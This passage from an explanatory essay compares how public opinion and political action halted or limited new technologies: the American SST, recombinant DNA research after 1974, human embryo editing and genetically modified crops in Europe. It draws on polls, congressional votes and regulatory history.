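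In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the SST program, tested how people would react to regular sonic booms. For five months, the 300,000 residents of Oklahoma City heard eight a day, averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot. At the end, 73 percent of those polled felt they could learn to tolerate booms of this intensity.

The question measured tolerance rather than support, since someone can learn to live with a noise and still wish it would stop. A clear majority was prepared to put up with the boom, but if the poll represented the whole city, the other 27 percent amounted to about 81,000 people. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 claimed compensation for damage such as broken glass and plaster. Oklahoma City depended heavily on aviation for jobs, so people in other cities might well have been less tolerant.

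Gallup's national polls showed growing concern about the environment in general. In 1965, Gallup listed ten national problems and asked people which three the government should concentrate on over the next year or two. Reducing air and water pollution ranked ninth, chosen by 17 percent. In late April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, it ranked second, chosen by 53 percent, according to Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*.

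These answers show that pollution had become more salient, but not what people thought about the SST. *The Supersonic Transport* credits widespread public opposition with stopping the project, but it gives no national poll on the aircraft. Its evidence is the complaints, the campaign and the behavior of politicians, which can't establish whether most Americans wanted the halt or how many would have changed their minds if reminded about Concorde.

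### The argument about losing the market

Two presidents gave rivalry as their main reason for building the SST. When Nixon decided in September 1969 to continue the program, he said he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport. Supporters also stressed jobs. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, predicted that 150,000 people would work directly or indirectly on the aircraft and that it would generate $6 billion to $7 billion in taxes over 20 years.

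Representative Pelly of Washington, Boeing's home state, told the House in March 1971 that the government would have spent $864 million on the airliner by the end of the month, according to the Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the 92d Congress, First Session* (1971). Finishing two prototypes would cost another $478 million, while canceling the contracts would cost $178 million. He argued that the country would get two aircraft instead of nothing for the $300 million difference. He compared the remaining costs fairly, but the prototypes were worth $300 million only if airlines would later buy the production model.

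Opponents doubted that rivals would gain much by continuing. In 1969 one of Nixon's own review panels concluded that the threat of foreign competition was not materializing, because Concorde would be noisy and expensive to operate. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, reminded Congress that it had heard the same warning about foreign competition after the Second World War, when Britain was paying for the first commercial jet, the Comet. The Comet cost much more to run than propeller aircraft, and several broke apart in flight.

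Opponents also attacked the American design. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on the program as a White House fellow, calculated that it would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against the project. When the Department of Transportation sent members of Congress a map of the contracts each state could expect, Eads drew another showing that most states would pay more in taxes than they would receive from the contracts.

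Representative Brooks, who had previously supported the SST, found that under the contract Boeing and the airlines could use the publicly funded research to build a slower aircraft and owe the government nothing. The government would recover its investment through royalties only if the finished aircraft met certain conditions, such as titanium construction and a cruising speed of at least 2.2 times the speed of sound.

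These critics argued that a halt would mean only a small loss to a rival. When people's support for a halt depends on what rivals do, this is an easier case to make than asking them to accept a large loss.

### How Congress ended the funding

Until 1970, Congress approved money for the SST by large margins. Senator Magnuson, who also represented Washington and led the project's supporters, boasted after the 1967 vote that he could have persuaded half of the 19 senators who opposed it. The table shows how quickly support fell.

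| Date | Chamber | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | House | Approve funding | 176–172 |
| December 3, 1970 | Senate | Remove funding | 52–41 |
| March 18, 1971 | House | Remove funding | 215–204 |
| March 24, 1971 | Senate | Refuse to restore funding | 51–46 |
| May 12, 1971 | House | Revive funding | 201–195 |
| May 19, 1971 | Senate | Remove funding again | 58–37 |

After the Senate first voted against the project, negotiators from the two chambers restored its funding. The House accepted their version on December 15, but the Senate killed it two weeks later, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023). The chambers then agreed to fund the project through March 1971 and hold a separate vote on its future.

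The House first voted 218 to 204 against further funding, then confirmed its decision on a roll call. N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* gives the second count as 215 to 204, while the League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971) gives 217 to 204. The Senate vote the following week (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*) seemed to settle the matter.

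In May the House reversed its earlier vote by a margin of six and restored $85.3 million for the airliner. Nixon congratulated its members in his *Statement About House Approval Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (The American Presidency Project) and promised not to allow production until all environmental concerns had been satisfied. A week later the Senate removed the money by a wider margin than before, according to Voteview.

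### Public opposition or doubtful profits

Bell (1974) argues in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* that neither the economic nor the environmental case was strong enough to stop the SST alone. He sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress, particularly those who had switched from support to opposition. Their answers are useful but not decisive, because politicians may explain a past vote with the reasons that sound best, and few can know how they would have voted on a quieter or cheaper aircraft.

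The timing of the change suggests that public attention mattered a great deal. Congress approved the 1969 request by about the usual margin, even though doubts about profits dated from before 1963 and some of Nixon's unfavorable reviews were public by then. The following year, the SST became an issue in the congressional elections, and challengers forced several senators who had supported it to come out against it. An aide to Magnuson said afterward that trading votes and applying pressure works only when an issue does not have the nation's full attention.

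Attention alone might not have stopped a profitable aircraft, though. If seven House members had changed sides on March 18, the funding would have survived. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had more important uses for the money in a weak economy. *The Great Boomdoggle*, a historian's paper on the campaign, instead considers the sonic boom the key to the opponents' victory.

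The two explanations overlap, because the sonic boom also reduced the expected profits. The FAA had based many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land. In 1969 the administration tried to calm the public by promising that the SST would not fly at supersonic speeds over the United States. This restriction would remove the aircraft's speed advantage on domestic routes and give airlines less reason to buy it. Public opposition to the noise had therefore strengthened the economic argument against the SST before most members of Congress turned against the project.

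### Why refusing money was enough

Both chambers of Congress had to approve spending on the SST each year, so the Senate could stop the project in May 1971 even though the House wanted to continue. In the freeze campaign, by contrast, winning a House vote achieved little. Most majorities that want a policy change fail to get it, but in the SST's case the developers needed Congress to act.

The Senate had to hold up the rest of the Department of Transportation's budget to block the SST, because Congress had put both in the same bill. Temporary spending laws also kept the project funded for almost four months after the Senate first voted against it.

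Congress cut funding for the SST but did not ban its development. Boeing could have continued with private money, and airlines had ordered 122 aircraft, according to HistoryLink. Boeing stopped instead, and 7,500 people lost their jobs. The funding cut ended the project only because no private investor replaced the government. Opponents of a technology that companies can finance themselves would need a ban, which requires a majority to pass a law rather than block one.

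### What the rivals gained

The Press (1971), a New Zealand newspaper, quoted the New York Times as saying that the Soviet Union could continue with its "dangerous toy" because it could ignore public opinion. The Press expected the American decision to encourage opponents in Britain and France, where voters were less agitated. Shurcliff's league paid for about a third of the British campaign against Concorde, but the British and French governments continued the project.

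The rivals that continued gained little commercially. Only the British and French national airlines bought Concorde, and just 14 aircraft entered regular service. Concorde's last commercial flight was in October 2003. The Tu-144's short and unsuccessful passenger service ended in June 1978. In terms of the two-country payoff model, the United States lost almost nothing by falling behind.

This doesn't prove that halting was safe at the time, since the rivals might have built better aircraft. Concorde also suffered from rising fuel prices and from American restrictions on where it could fly at full speed. But an American SST would have faced both, and the 1969 review had identified Concorde's main weaknesses before Congress voted.

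### The ban on supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special authorization. The rule also applied to foreign airlines, so it closed part of the market to the countries that had continued building supersonic airliners. A country with a large market can sometimes limit what a rival earns from a technology even if it can't persuade the rival to stop building it.

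Accounts differ on how much public opinion influenced the rule. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, attributes the rule to surveys in which people worried about noise. *Aerospace America* attributes it to complaints about booms from military aircraft. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) emphasizes that in 1973 researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and nobody could monitor and control booms well enough to enforce a limit. These explanations are compatible, since regulators would have had little reason to look for an acceptable level if nobody had objected to the noise.

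The FAA said even then that aircraft might someday fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. Companies such as Boom Supersonic now hope to do this. One method is to fly at high altitude only slightly faster than sound, so that the warmer air below can bend the shock waves upward before they reach the ground.

On June 6, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, that told the FAA to repeal the ban. The deadline was December 3, 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, but the agency did not propose a replacement until June 30, 2026. The proposal would allow supersonic flight over land if the aircraft's boom was no more than 0.11 psf at the surface. That is about one-twelfth of the average boom in the Oklahoma City test and one-eighteenth of the boom Boeing's SST would have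 produced at cruise.

An aircraft as loud as Boeing's would still be illegal on ordinary flights over land. The proposal would end the ban on speed but keep most of the noise protection that the SST's opponents had wanted. The FAA again appeals to American leadership, this time to justify looser regulation instead of public funding. It does not want to wait for an international noise standard, which it expects around 2031.

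In March 2026 the House passed, by voice vote, a bill that would require the FAA to lift the ban on supersonic flight within a year, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill in July. The ban was still in force when the public comment period ended on August 17, 2026. The FAA also has to set standards for takeoff and landing noise, and *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the agency has until mid-2027 to complete the remaining work.

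## Genetic engineering in laboratories and human embryos

In 1974, leading biologists halted some of their own genetic engineering experiments before most of the public had heard of the work, whereas opponents of the SST had to outvote the people who wanted to build it.

The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1972, biologists in California found that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends. Any two pieces cut this way can join, whatever organisms they come from. Biologists could therefore splice an animal or virus gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and let bacteria copy it.

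### The 1974 suspension

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object, and by the fall Berg had postponed that part of the work, as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, during much of the later dispute.

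In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard how easily the new enzyme could splice DNA and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

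The letter left most recombinant research alone. Berg and his colleagues asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plans to put other animal DNA into bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Two signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had pioneered the splicing method, so they were giving up part of their own lead.

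The suspension had no legal force and many scientists protested, but it was "universally observed," according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Because nobody inspected laboratories, this can only mean that no breach came to light.

### Why laboratories abroad joined

If American laboratories alone had stopped, European ones would have gained a head start. Berg's committee tried to prevent this by appealing to scientists everywhere and publishing in both the British journal Nature and the American journal Science, as Time's *Doomsday* notes. The committee also proposed an international meeting early in 1975, so a laboratory that joined could expect to lose months rather than years.

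The way scientists earn credit probably helped too. Biologists get recognition for a discovery by publishing their evidence for others to check, so anyone who broke the suspension to get ahead would have had to reveal the breach to benefit from it. Some European laboratories, including those of François Jacob and Jacques Monod in Paris, also received NIH grants and had reason to stay on good terms with American colleagues. The danger was another reason to join, since an escaped microbe would threaten a laboratory's own staff first.

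Ephraim Anderson, who studied plasmids in London, wrote to Nature that he wished the Americans had presented their statement "less pompously," but he attended the international meeting the following February.

### From Asilomar to federal guidelines

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Roughly 60 of the scientists invited came from 12 other countries, and five participants were from the Soviet Union. The organizers chose people for their expertise in the research, so most of those deciding whether to resume it wanted to do it. Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter asking for the halt to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed it.

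James Watson, who had signed Berg's appeal, now wanted to end the halt without strict categories of permitted work. Others feared being blamed for an accident. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts and government agencies might hold scientists responsible, and Fredrickson thinks this strengthened the scientists' resolve to settle the matter themselves. The next morning an overwhelming majority approved the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Four or five people opposed the final text.

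The safeguards were physical containment, in laboratories built to keep organisms in, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner promoted biological containment at the meeting. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more protection it needed, and scientists agreed not to do some experiments at all.

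A day after the conference ended, an NIH committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976 the NIH replaced them with detailed guidelines, which prohibited some experiments and assigned others to four levels of laboratory, from P1 to P4. A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants, but a company using its own money could legally ignore them. The suspension had lasted about seven months, but the restrictions that followed did not loosen substantially until the end of 1978.

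### The Cambridge decision

Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory brought the issue before the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that after two crowded hearings, the council voted 5 to 4 on July 7, 1976, for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. The moratorium did not cover lower-risk work or work outside the city.

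The council also set up a review board of residents. Its seven members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and another 25 hours of deliberation.

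In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council agreed unanimously in February, with even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, the research's best-known opponent, voting in favor. Dalton's report at the time, *City Council Approves DNA Research*, noted that the board's proposals became law. According to the National Library of Medicine, the proposals required, among other things, that each institution's safety committee include a representative of the laboratory technicians and that workers undergo specific safety training. Unlike the NIH guidelines, a city ordinance applied no matter who paid for the research.

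The board's work resembled a public consultation survey, but its members had about 100 hours of preparation instead of half an hour. Seven people can't represent a city, and according to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favored the research presented the more polished case. But The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement." The residents could choose safety rules instead of a halt or unregulated work, and those rules won the support of a council that had been almost evenly split.

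### Why Congress passed no law

In early 1977 there was a near-consensus that Congress would regulate the research in some form, and the main questions were how broadly and how strictly (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). Members introduced more than a dozen bills over the next few years, but none became law.

The House's Recombinant DNA Act would have applied the NIH's safety requirements to all public and private research for two years, according to Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a discussion paper for a House subcommittee. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would instead have created a permanent system in which a federal commission licensed laboratories. Six of the commission's 11 members would have come from outside biology, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*.

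Many researchers had at first asked Congress for a law that would replace local rules with one national set. But they feared that Congress would let states and cities impose stricter limits or ban the research entirely, Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories*. A federal law would then have added a layer of regulation without removing the local rules they most disliked.

New evidence also weakened the case for legislation. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts concluded that the strain of *E. coli* used in laboratories was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Sullivan found that some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm now considered the work safe and were lobbying against Kennedy's bill. This must have hurt the bill, because legislators had learned of the danger from scientists. Kennedy dropped it later that year.

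Foreign competition probably played a smaller part in researchers' opposition to Kennedy's bill. Strict American rules could have driven research abroad, but researchers would have had reason to oppose the bill even if no other country had been doing the work. Local bans were such a worry because a Cambridge biologist's closest competitor was often in California. Critics also stressed that a strict law might delay advances such as a cure for cancer or crops that need no fertilizer, as in Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

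Competition became a more prominent argument as an industry developed. According to the National Academies, Senator Albert Gore later warned of "serious competition from other nations" and wanted the government to encourage biotechnology. By then fears about safety had largely faded, and politicians were discussing how to keep the country's lead rather than whether to halt the technology.

### The 1987 survey

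Congress's research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, had the polling firm Louis Harris interview 1,273 American adults in October and November 1986 for its *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987). Sixty-two percent thought the benefits of science would outweigh the risks, up from 58 percent in a 1980 Harris survey, according to *Mixed views of biotech*, a summary in Science. Chance could explain much of this small increase.

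Most respondents also wanted strict regulation of genetic engineering, but far fewer rejected the technology itself. The Office of Technology Assessment found that 24 percent agreed both that people have "no business meddling with nature" and that humanity would be better off not knowing how to alter cells. People who hold both views are the most likely to support a permanent halt. The majority position was closer to the Asilomar agreement, under which the work continued with safeguards.

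These opinions may not have been firm. More than 63 percent of the respondents said they knew little or nothing about the field, The Scientist reported. In another survey, for the drug company Novo Laboratories, 80 percent either had not heard of genetic engineering or felt they knew too little to comment on regulating it. The first survey also came almost a decade after Congress gave up on a law, so it can't show that public opinion defeated the bills.

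### What people think about editing embryos

Gene therapy for a sick child changes only that child's cells. Editing an embryo can change every cell of the person it becomes, including the sperm or eggs, so descendants may inherit the change. Scientists call this heritable or germline editing. It became feasible after 2012, when researchers turned CRISPR, a bacterial defense against viruses, into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point.

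In the spring of 2018, the Pew Research Center asked about 2,500 Americans whether changing a baby's genetic characteristics was "an appropriate use of medical technology" or "taking medical technology too far." The answers depended on the purpose:

| Purpose of the change | Appropriate use |
|---|---|
| To treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth | 72% |
| To reduce the risk of a serious disease later in life | 60% |
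| To make the baby more intelligent | 19% |

Pew then asked about developing the technique if that meant testing on human embryos, and 65 percent said this would be taking technology too far. Researchers could hardly develop it any other way. Since 72 percent approved of treating disease at birth, at least 37 percent of respondents must have approved of the treatment while rejecting the tests it would require.

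Two years earlier, the news site STAT and Harvard's public health school asked whether changing unborn babies' genes to reduce their risk of serious disease should be legal or illegal. Sixty-five percent said illegal, whereas 60 percent in Pew's survey called a similar use appropriate. Opinion may have changed, but the wording probably explains part of the gap, since "medical technology" suggests a doctor's treatment and "illegal" suggests something dangerous. Neither pollster mentioned other countries, so the results don't show how many people would support a halt while a rival continued.

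### He Jiankui and the Chinese response

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had reliable ways to keep a father from infecting his children, so critics questioned the medical need for the experiment. A court later revealed a third child.

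Chinese rules from 2003 prohibited implanting edited embryos but set no specific criminal penalty. A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of practicing medicine illegally. He spent three years in prison and was fined three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. In 2021 an amendment to China's criminal law made implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

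China's government punished He Jiankui, though it could have protected his experiment as a lead over other countries, perhaps because the experiment brought more embarrassment abroad than advantage at home. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2019), the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced a plan in 2019 to follow He, but Russia's health ministry called such work premature.

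### Calls for a moratorium and the American budget clause

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called in Nature for a moratorium on implanting edited embryos. They proposed that each country pledge not to allow this for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad agreement among its citizens. They did not propose a treaty, and they would have allowed laboratory research on embryos that nobody intended to implant.

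Several scientific bodies preferred to set standards for eventual use. In 2020 an international commission described conditions under which countries might allow heritable editing. The legal scholar Kerry Macintosh objected to a moratorium. According to BioEdge (2025), she argues that people already favor the status quo and that a moratorium would reinforce this bias, making it harder to agree even on correcting dangerous mutations. She also thinks existing federal laws give the public enough control.

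In 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other organizations in the field called for a ten-year moratorium. In ISCT (2025), the society points out that couples at risk of passing on a severe disease can already test embryos before implanting them or use donated sperm or eggs. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, add that safety is unproven and that questions of ethics and oversight are unresolved. Companies that treat patients after birth have little to lose from such a moratorium, and a scandal over edited babies could harm their own business. That doesn't make their reasons wrong, but they give up less by holding back than Boyer and Cohen did in 1974.

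The United States already had a stronger limit. In December 2015 Congress added a clause to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) annual budget, and it has renewed the clause repeatedly since. Anyone who wants to test a new medical treatment on people must first apply to the FDA. The clause forbids the agency from spending money to receive applications for trials that would use embryos with heritable genetic changes, and prevents any such application from taking effect. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* reports that the fiscal 2027 budget bill includes the clause as Section 734.

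Unlike the cut in SST funding, the embryo clause blocks a permit, so private money can't get around it. But it is a weaker guarantee than an ordinary law, because it lapses unless Congress renews it in each budget. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee restored it within weeks. Macintosh is right that elected politicians control the clause, though few voters can have noticed a sentence deep inside a spending bill.

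The clause also blocks three-person IVF, which replaces faulty DNA outside the cell's nucleus with a donor's. Britain legalized the technique in 2015, and in 2025 doctors there reported the births of eight children conceived with it. Despite Britain's progress, the technique was still prohibited in the United States in November 2026, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing.

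### Comparing the two limits

| | Suspension of 1974 | Limits on editing embryos for birth |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About seven months, then safety rules | In the United States, since December 2015 |
| Legal force | None | A budget clause in the United States, criminal law in China |
| Work still allowed | Most recombinant research | Laboratory research on embryos |
| Gain for a rival that continued | Credit for discoveries, and perhaps an early lead in industry | Fees from patients and experience with the technique |

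In the two-country payoff model, embryo editing for disease is close to the case in which a country should halt whatever its rival does, because most of the harm would fall on children and families in the country that allowed it, and a country that refused would lose little. Recombinant DNA looked different in 1974 because a dangerous microbe could cross borders. A country that halted its own research would still have been exposed to accidents elsewhere, and a long halt could have made it lose a lead in a promising science. Keeping the suspension short reduced the risk of losing that lead.

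If editing could reliably make people more intelligent, a government might fear falling behind a country that allowed it, although the advantage would take decades to appear. Pew found in 2018 that only 19 percent of Americans considered this use appropriate, but it did not ask what they would think if another country were already doing it.

### Laboratories and companies in 2026

In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University described using base editing on human embryos that were not intended for pregnancy. Base editing changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Few embryos showed unwanted changes, but in most of them the edit appeared in only some cells. Embryos survived only if the team delivered the editing tool as a protein.

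No federal law prohibits such experiments if they are privately funded, though for about three decades Congress has refused to fund research that creates or destroys embryos. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited the work in American academic laboratories, and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Egli disagreed that his work makes enhancement more feasible, pointing to the harm it did to some embryos. Researchers in China had been doing similar experiments since 2017, so an informal halt in the United States had not stopped the research elsewhere.

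The Hastings Center's *Off Target* warns that enthusiastic news coverage of the Columbia experiment makes embryo editing look safer and more inevitable than the evidence supports. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, the biologist Paul Knoepfler (2026) responded to the experiment by calling for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing.

Undark (2026) names three American start-ups that have sought to bring the technique to patients: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. According to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, the first two had closed by April 2026, Manhattan Genomics after about four months. Manhattan Genomics co-founder Cathy Tie then started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States, under independent ethical review, on severe inherited diseases.

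Preventive has $30 million, and its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says that editing could become one of the century's most important health technologies if it proves safe (Piquard, 2026, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*).

When Congress passed the clause in 2015, it blocked little that anyone was ready to do. It now affects the plans of a company called Preventive. A reporter who investigated the company told KQED that it has been looking for a place to do its research outside the United States, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. She could not establish whether Preventive would then treat American clients.

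Fertility medicine has a precedent for going abroad. In 2016 the New York doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy conceived through three-person IVF, after implanting the embryo in Mexico. The following year the FDA told him in a letter to stop marketing the technique in the United States.

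## Votes and moratoria on genetically modified crops

Patients can avoid a halt on embryo editing by going abroad, whereas genetically modified (GM) crops reach countries that don't grow them through grain imports.

GM crops are plants whose DNA breeders have altered in the laboratory. The first ones planted widely, from 1996, were mostly transgenic, meaning they carried genes from another species, such as a bacterium. The added genes let the plant survive a weedkiller or produce a substance that kills insects. By 2009, American farmers planted GM varieties on 85 percent of their corn acres and 91 percent of their soybean acres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010). The European Union, Switzerland and the voters of Maui County in Hawaii all tried to keep such crops out of their fields while farmers elsewhere kept growing them.

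### What Europeans thought of GM food

In February 2010, interviewers for the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, described GM food and its possible benefits, such as resistance to plant diseases. They then asked whether people agreed that GM food should be encouraged. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* reports that across the EU, 23 percent agreed, 61 percent disagreed and 16 percent didn't know. Five years earlier, 27 percent had agreed and 57 percent had disagreed.

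The table shows the percentage of people with an opinion who agreed. The last row shows how many of the 15 countries that belonged to the EU in 1996 had a majority in favor.

| | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
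| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |
| Countries with a majority in favor | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Support for GM food fell sharply between 1996 and 1999. In 1996, scientists linked a fatal human brain disease to beef from cattle with mad cow disease, after British officials had insisted that the meat was safe. In 1999, high levels of dioxin turned up in Belgian meat and eggs. GM food caused neither crisis, but both gave people reason to doubt regulators who said GM food was safe. In the 2010 survey, supporters and opponents differed more in their beliefs about its safety than in any other belief.

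The 61 percent figure probably overstates support for a halt, because people can disagree that a food "should be encouraged" without wanting to ban it. The interviewers also didn't mention a downside or a competitor. But unlike people answering a question about a future arms race, Europeans in 2010 had already seen rivals continue with the technology for over a decade.

### The suspension of approvals

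Nobody in the EU could plant or sell a GM crop without official approval, which required the support of enough national governments. In the late 1990s, a group of governments began to withhold that support until the EU had stricter rules for labeling and tracing GM products. With minor exceptions, the EU approved nothing from 1998 to 2004, and by January 2004, 22 products were waiting for approval.

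The EU passed no law to impose this halt and later denied that the halt existed. The governments only had to refuse something that developers needed, as the senators did when they stopped the American supersonic airliner.

In the three years before the suspension, American exporters sold the EU about $300 million of corn a year, mainly to Spain and Portugal. Sales then fell to less than a tenth of that, according to the Congressional Research Service. The EU had already approved one American GM variety, but farmers in the United States also grew others, and exporters couldn't easily keep the varieties separate.

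The governments got their new rules in 2003. Food sellers must label a product if more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient comes from an approved GM crop, and companies must keep records that trace such crops from farm to shop. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed need no label. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a type of corn that was approved as food but not for planting in Europe.

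### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). They grew 80 percent of the world's GM crops, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006). WTO rules let a country restrict food imports to protect health, but it must base the restriction on scientific evidence and decide on approvals without undue delay.

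The WTO's panel reported in September 2006 that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and had unduly delayed decisions on 24 of the 27 products in the complaint. It also ruled against bans by Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg on products that the EU had already approved, because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments. But the panel didn't require the EU to change its system of approvals, and it rejected most of the complainants' other claims.

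The complainants gained little from their victory. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate against European exports, then agreed a month later to suspend the proceedings. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, from the American trade office (USTR), still lists the case as pending. Canada and Argentina settled for twice-yearly talks with the EU. When Canada settled in 2009, the American biotechnology industry's trade group complained that 70 products were waiting for European approval, up from 40 the year before (BIO, 2009).

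A WTO ruling against a halt can make it expensive by allowing other countries to impose tariffs, but the ruling can't make governments want GM crops or shoppers buy them. In 2009, European farmers grew GM crops on about 95,000 hectares, less than 0.1 percent of the world's GM crop area.

### National bans and the 2015 law

The countries that lost at the WTO mostly kept their bans. France added one in 2008, a year after its farmers had planted about 22,000 hectares of GM corn, so this ban stopped farmers from growing a crop they were already using. By 2010 six countries had bans under a clause meant for new evidence of danger, but they struggled to provide that evidence.

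The Commission responded by letting each country decide for itself. A directive adopted in March 2015 allows governments to ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. Governments therefore no longer had to claim that a crop was dangerous, which the 2006 ruling had condemned them for doing without assessing the danger. Within months, 17 countries and regions of two others had opted out of growing the only GM corn then approved for planting.

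The directive lets governments ban the growing of GM crops, which their farmers hardly used, but not imports. In October 2015 the European Parliament overwhelmingly rejected a second proposal, which would have let countries also ban the use of approved GM food and feed. One objection was that Europe's livestock farmers depend on imported soybeans, most of which are GM.

In 2010, support for GM food was generally among the lowest in countries with bans and among the highest in countries that grew GM crops, though Hungary and Romania were exceptions. This pattern doesn't establish whether opinion or policy came first, since people may also come to accept crops they see growing nearby.

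### New rules for gene-edited plants

CRISPR and similar tools can alter a plant without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants edited with these methods fall under the 2001 law on GM organisms. In 2021 a Commission study found that law unsuitable for such plants, and in 2023 the Commission proposed a new one.

The EU adopted the law on June 17, 2026. It has been in force since July 16, 2026, but it will apply only from July 17, 2028, and until then edited plants remain under the old rules, according to the European Commission. The text, the European Union's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), creates two categories:

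- Category 1 covers plants whose changes could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. They are exempt from the GM rules, so food made from them needs no GM label. Seed for farmers must carry a label, and organic farmers may not use it.
- Category 2 covers all other edited plants, including any that breeders have edited to tolerate a weedkiller or produce an insecticide. The GM rules still apply, and countries can still ban their cultivation.

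Transgenic crops also remain under the old rules.

#### How much competitiveness mattered

One of the law's stated aims is to make European farming and food more competitive globally. After the vote, Parliament's lead negotiator said that members had chosen "innovation, competitiveness, and food security," according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. The United States, Canada and China already did not treat such plants as GM, according to the Swiss academy of sciences' site naturalsciences.ch.

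The law gives two other reasons, which are that category 1 plants carry risks comparable to those of conventional plants and that laboratories often can't tell an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA. An exporter could therefore ship edited wheat to Europe as ordinary wheat, and customs officers often couldn't prove otherwise. This makes a halt that depends on border checks much harder to maintain.

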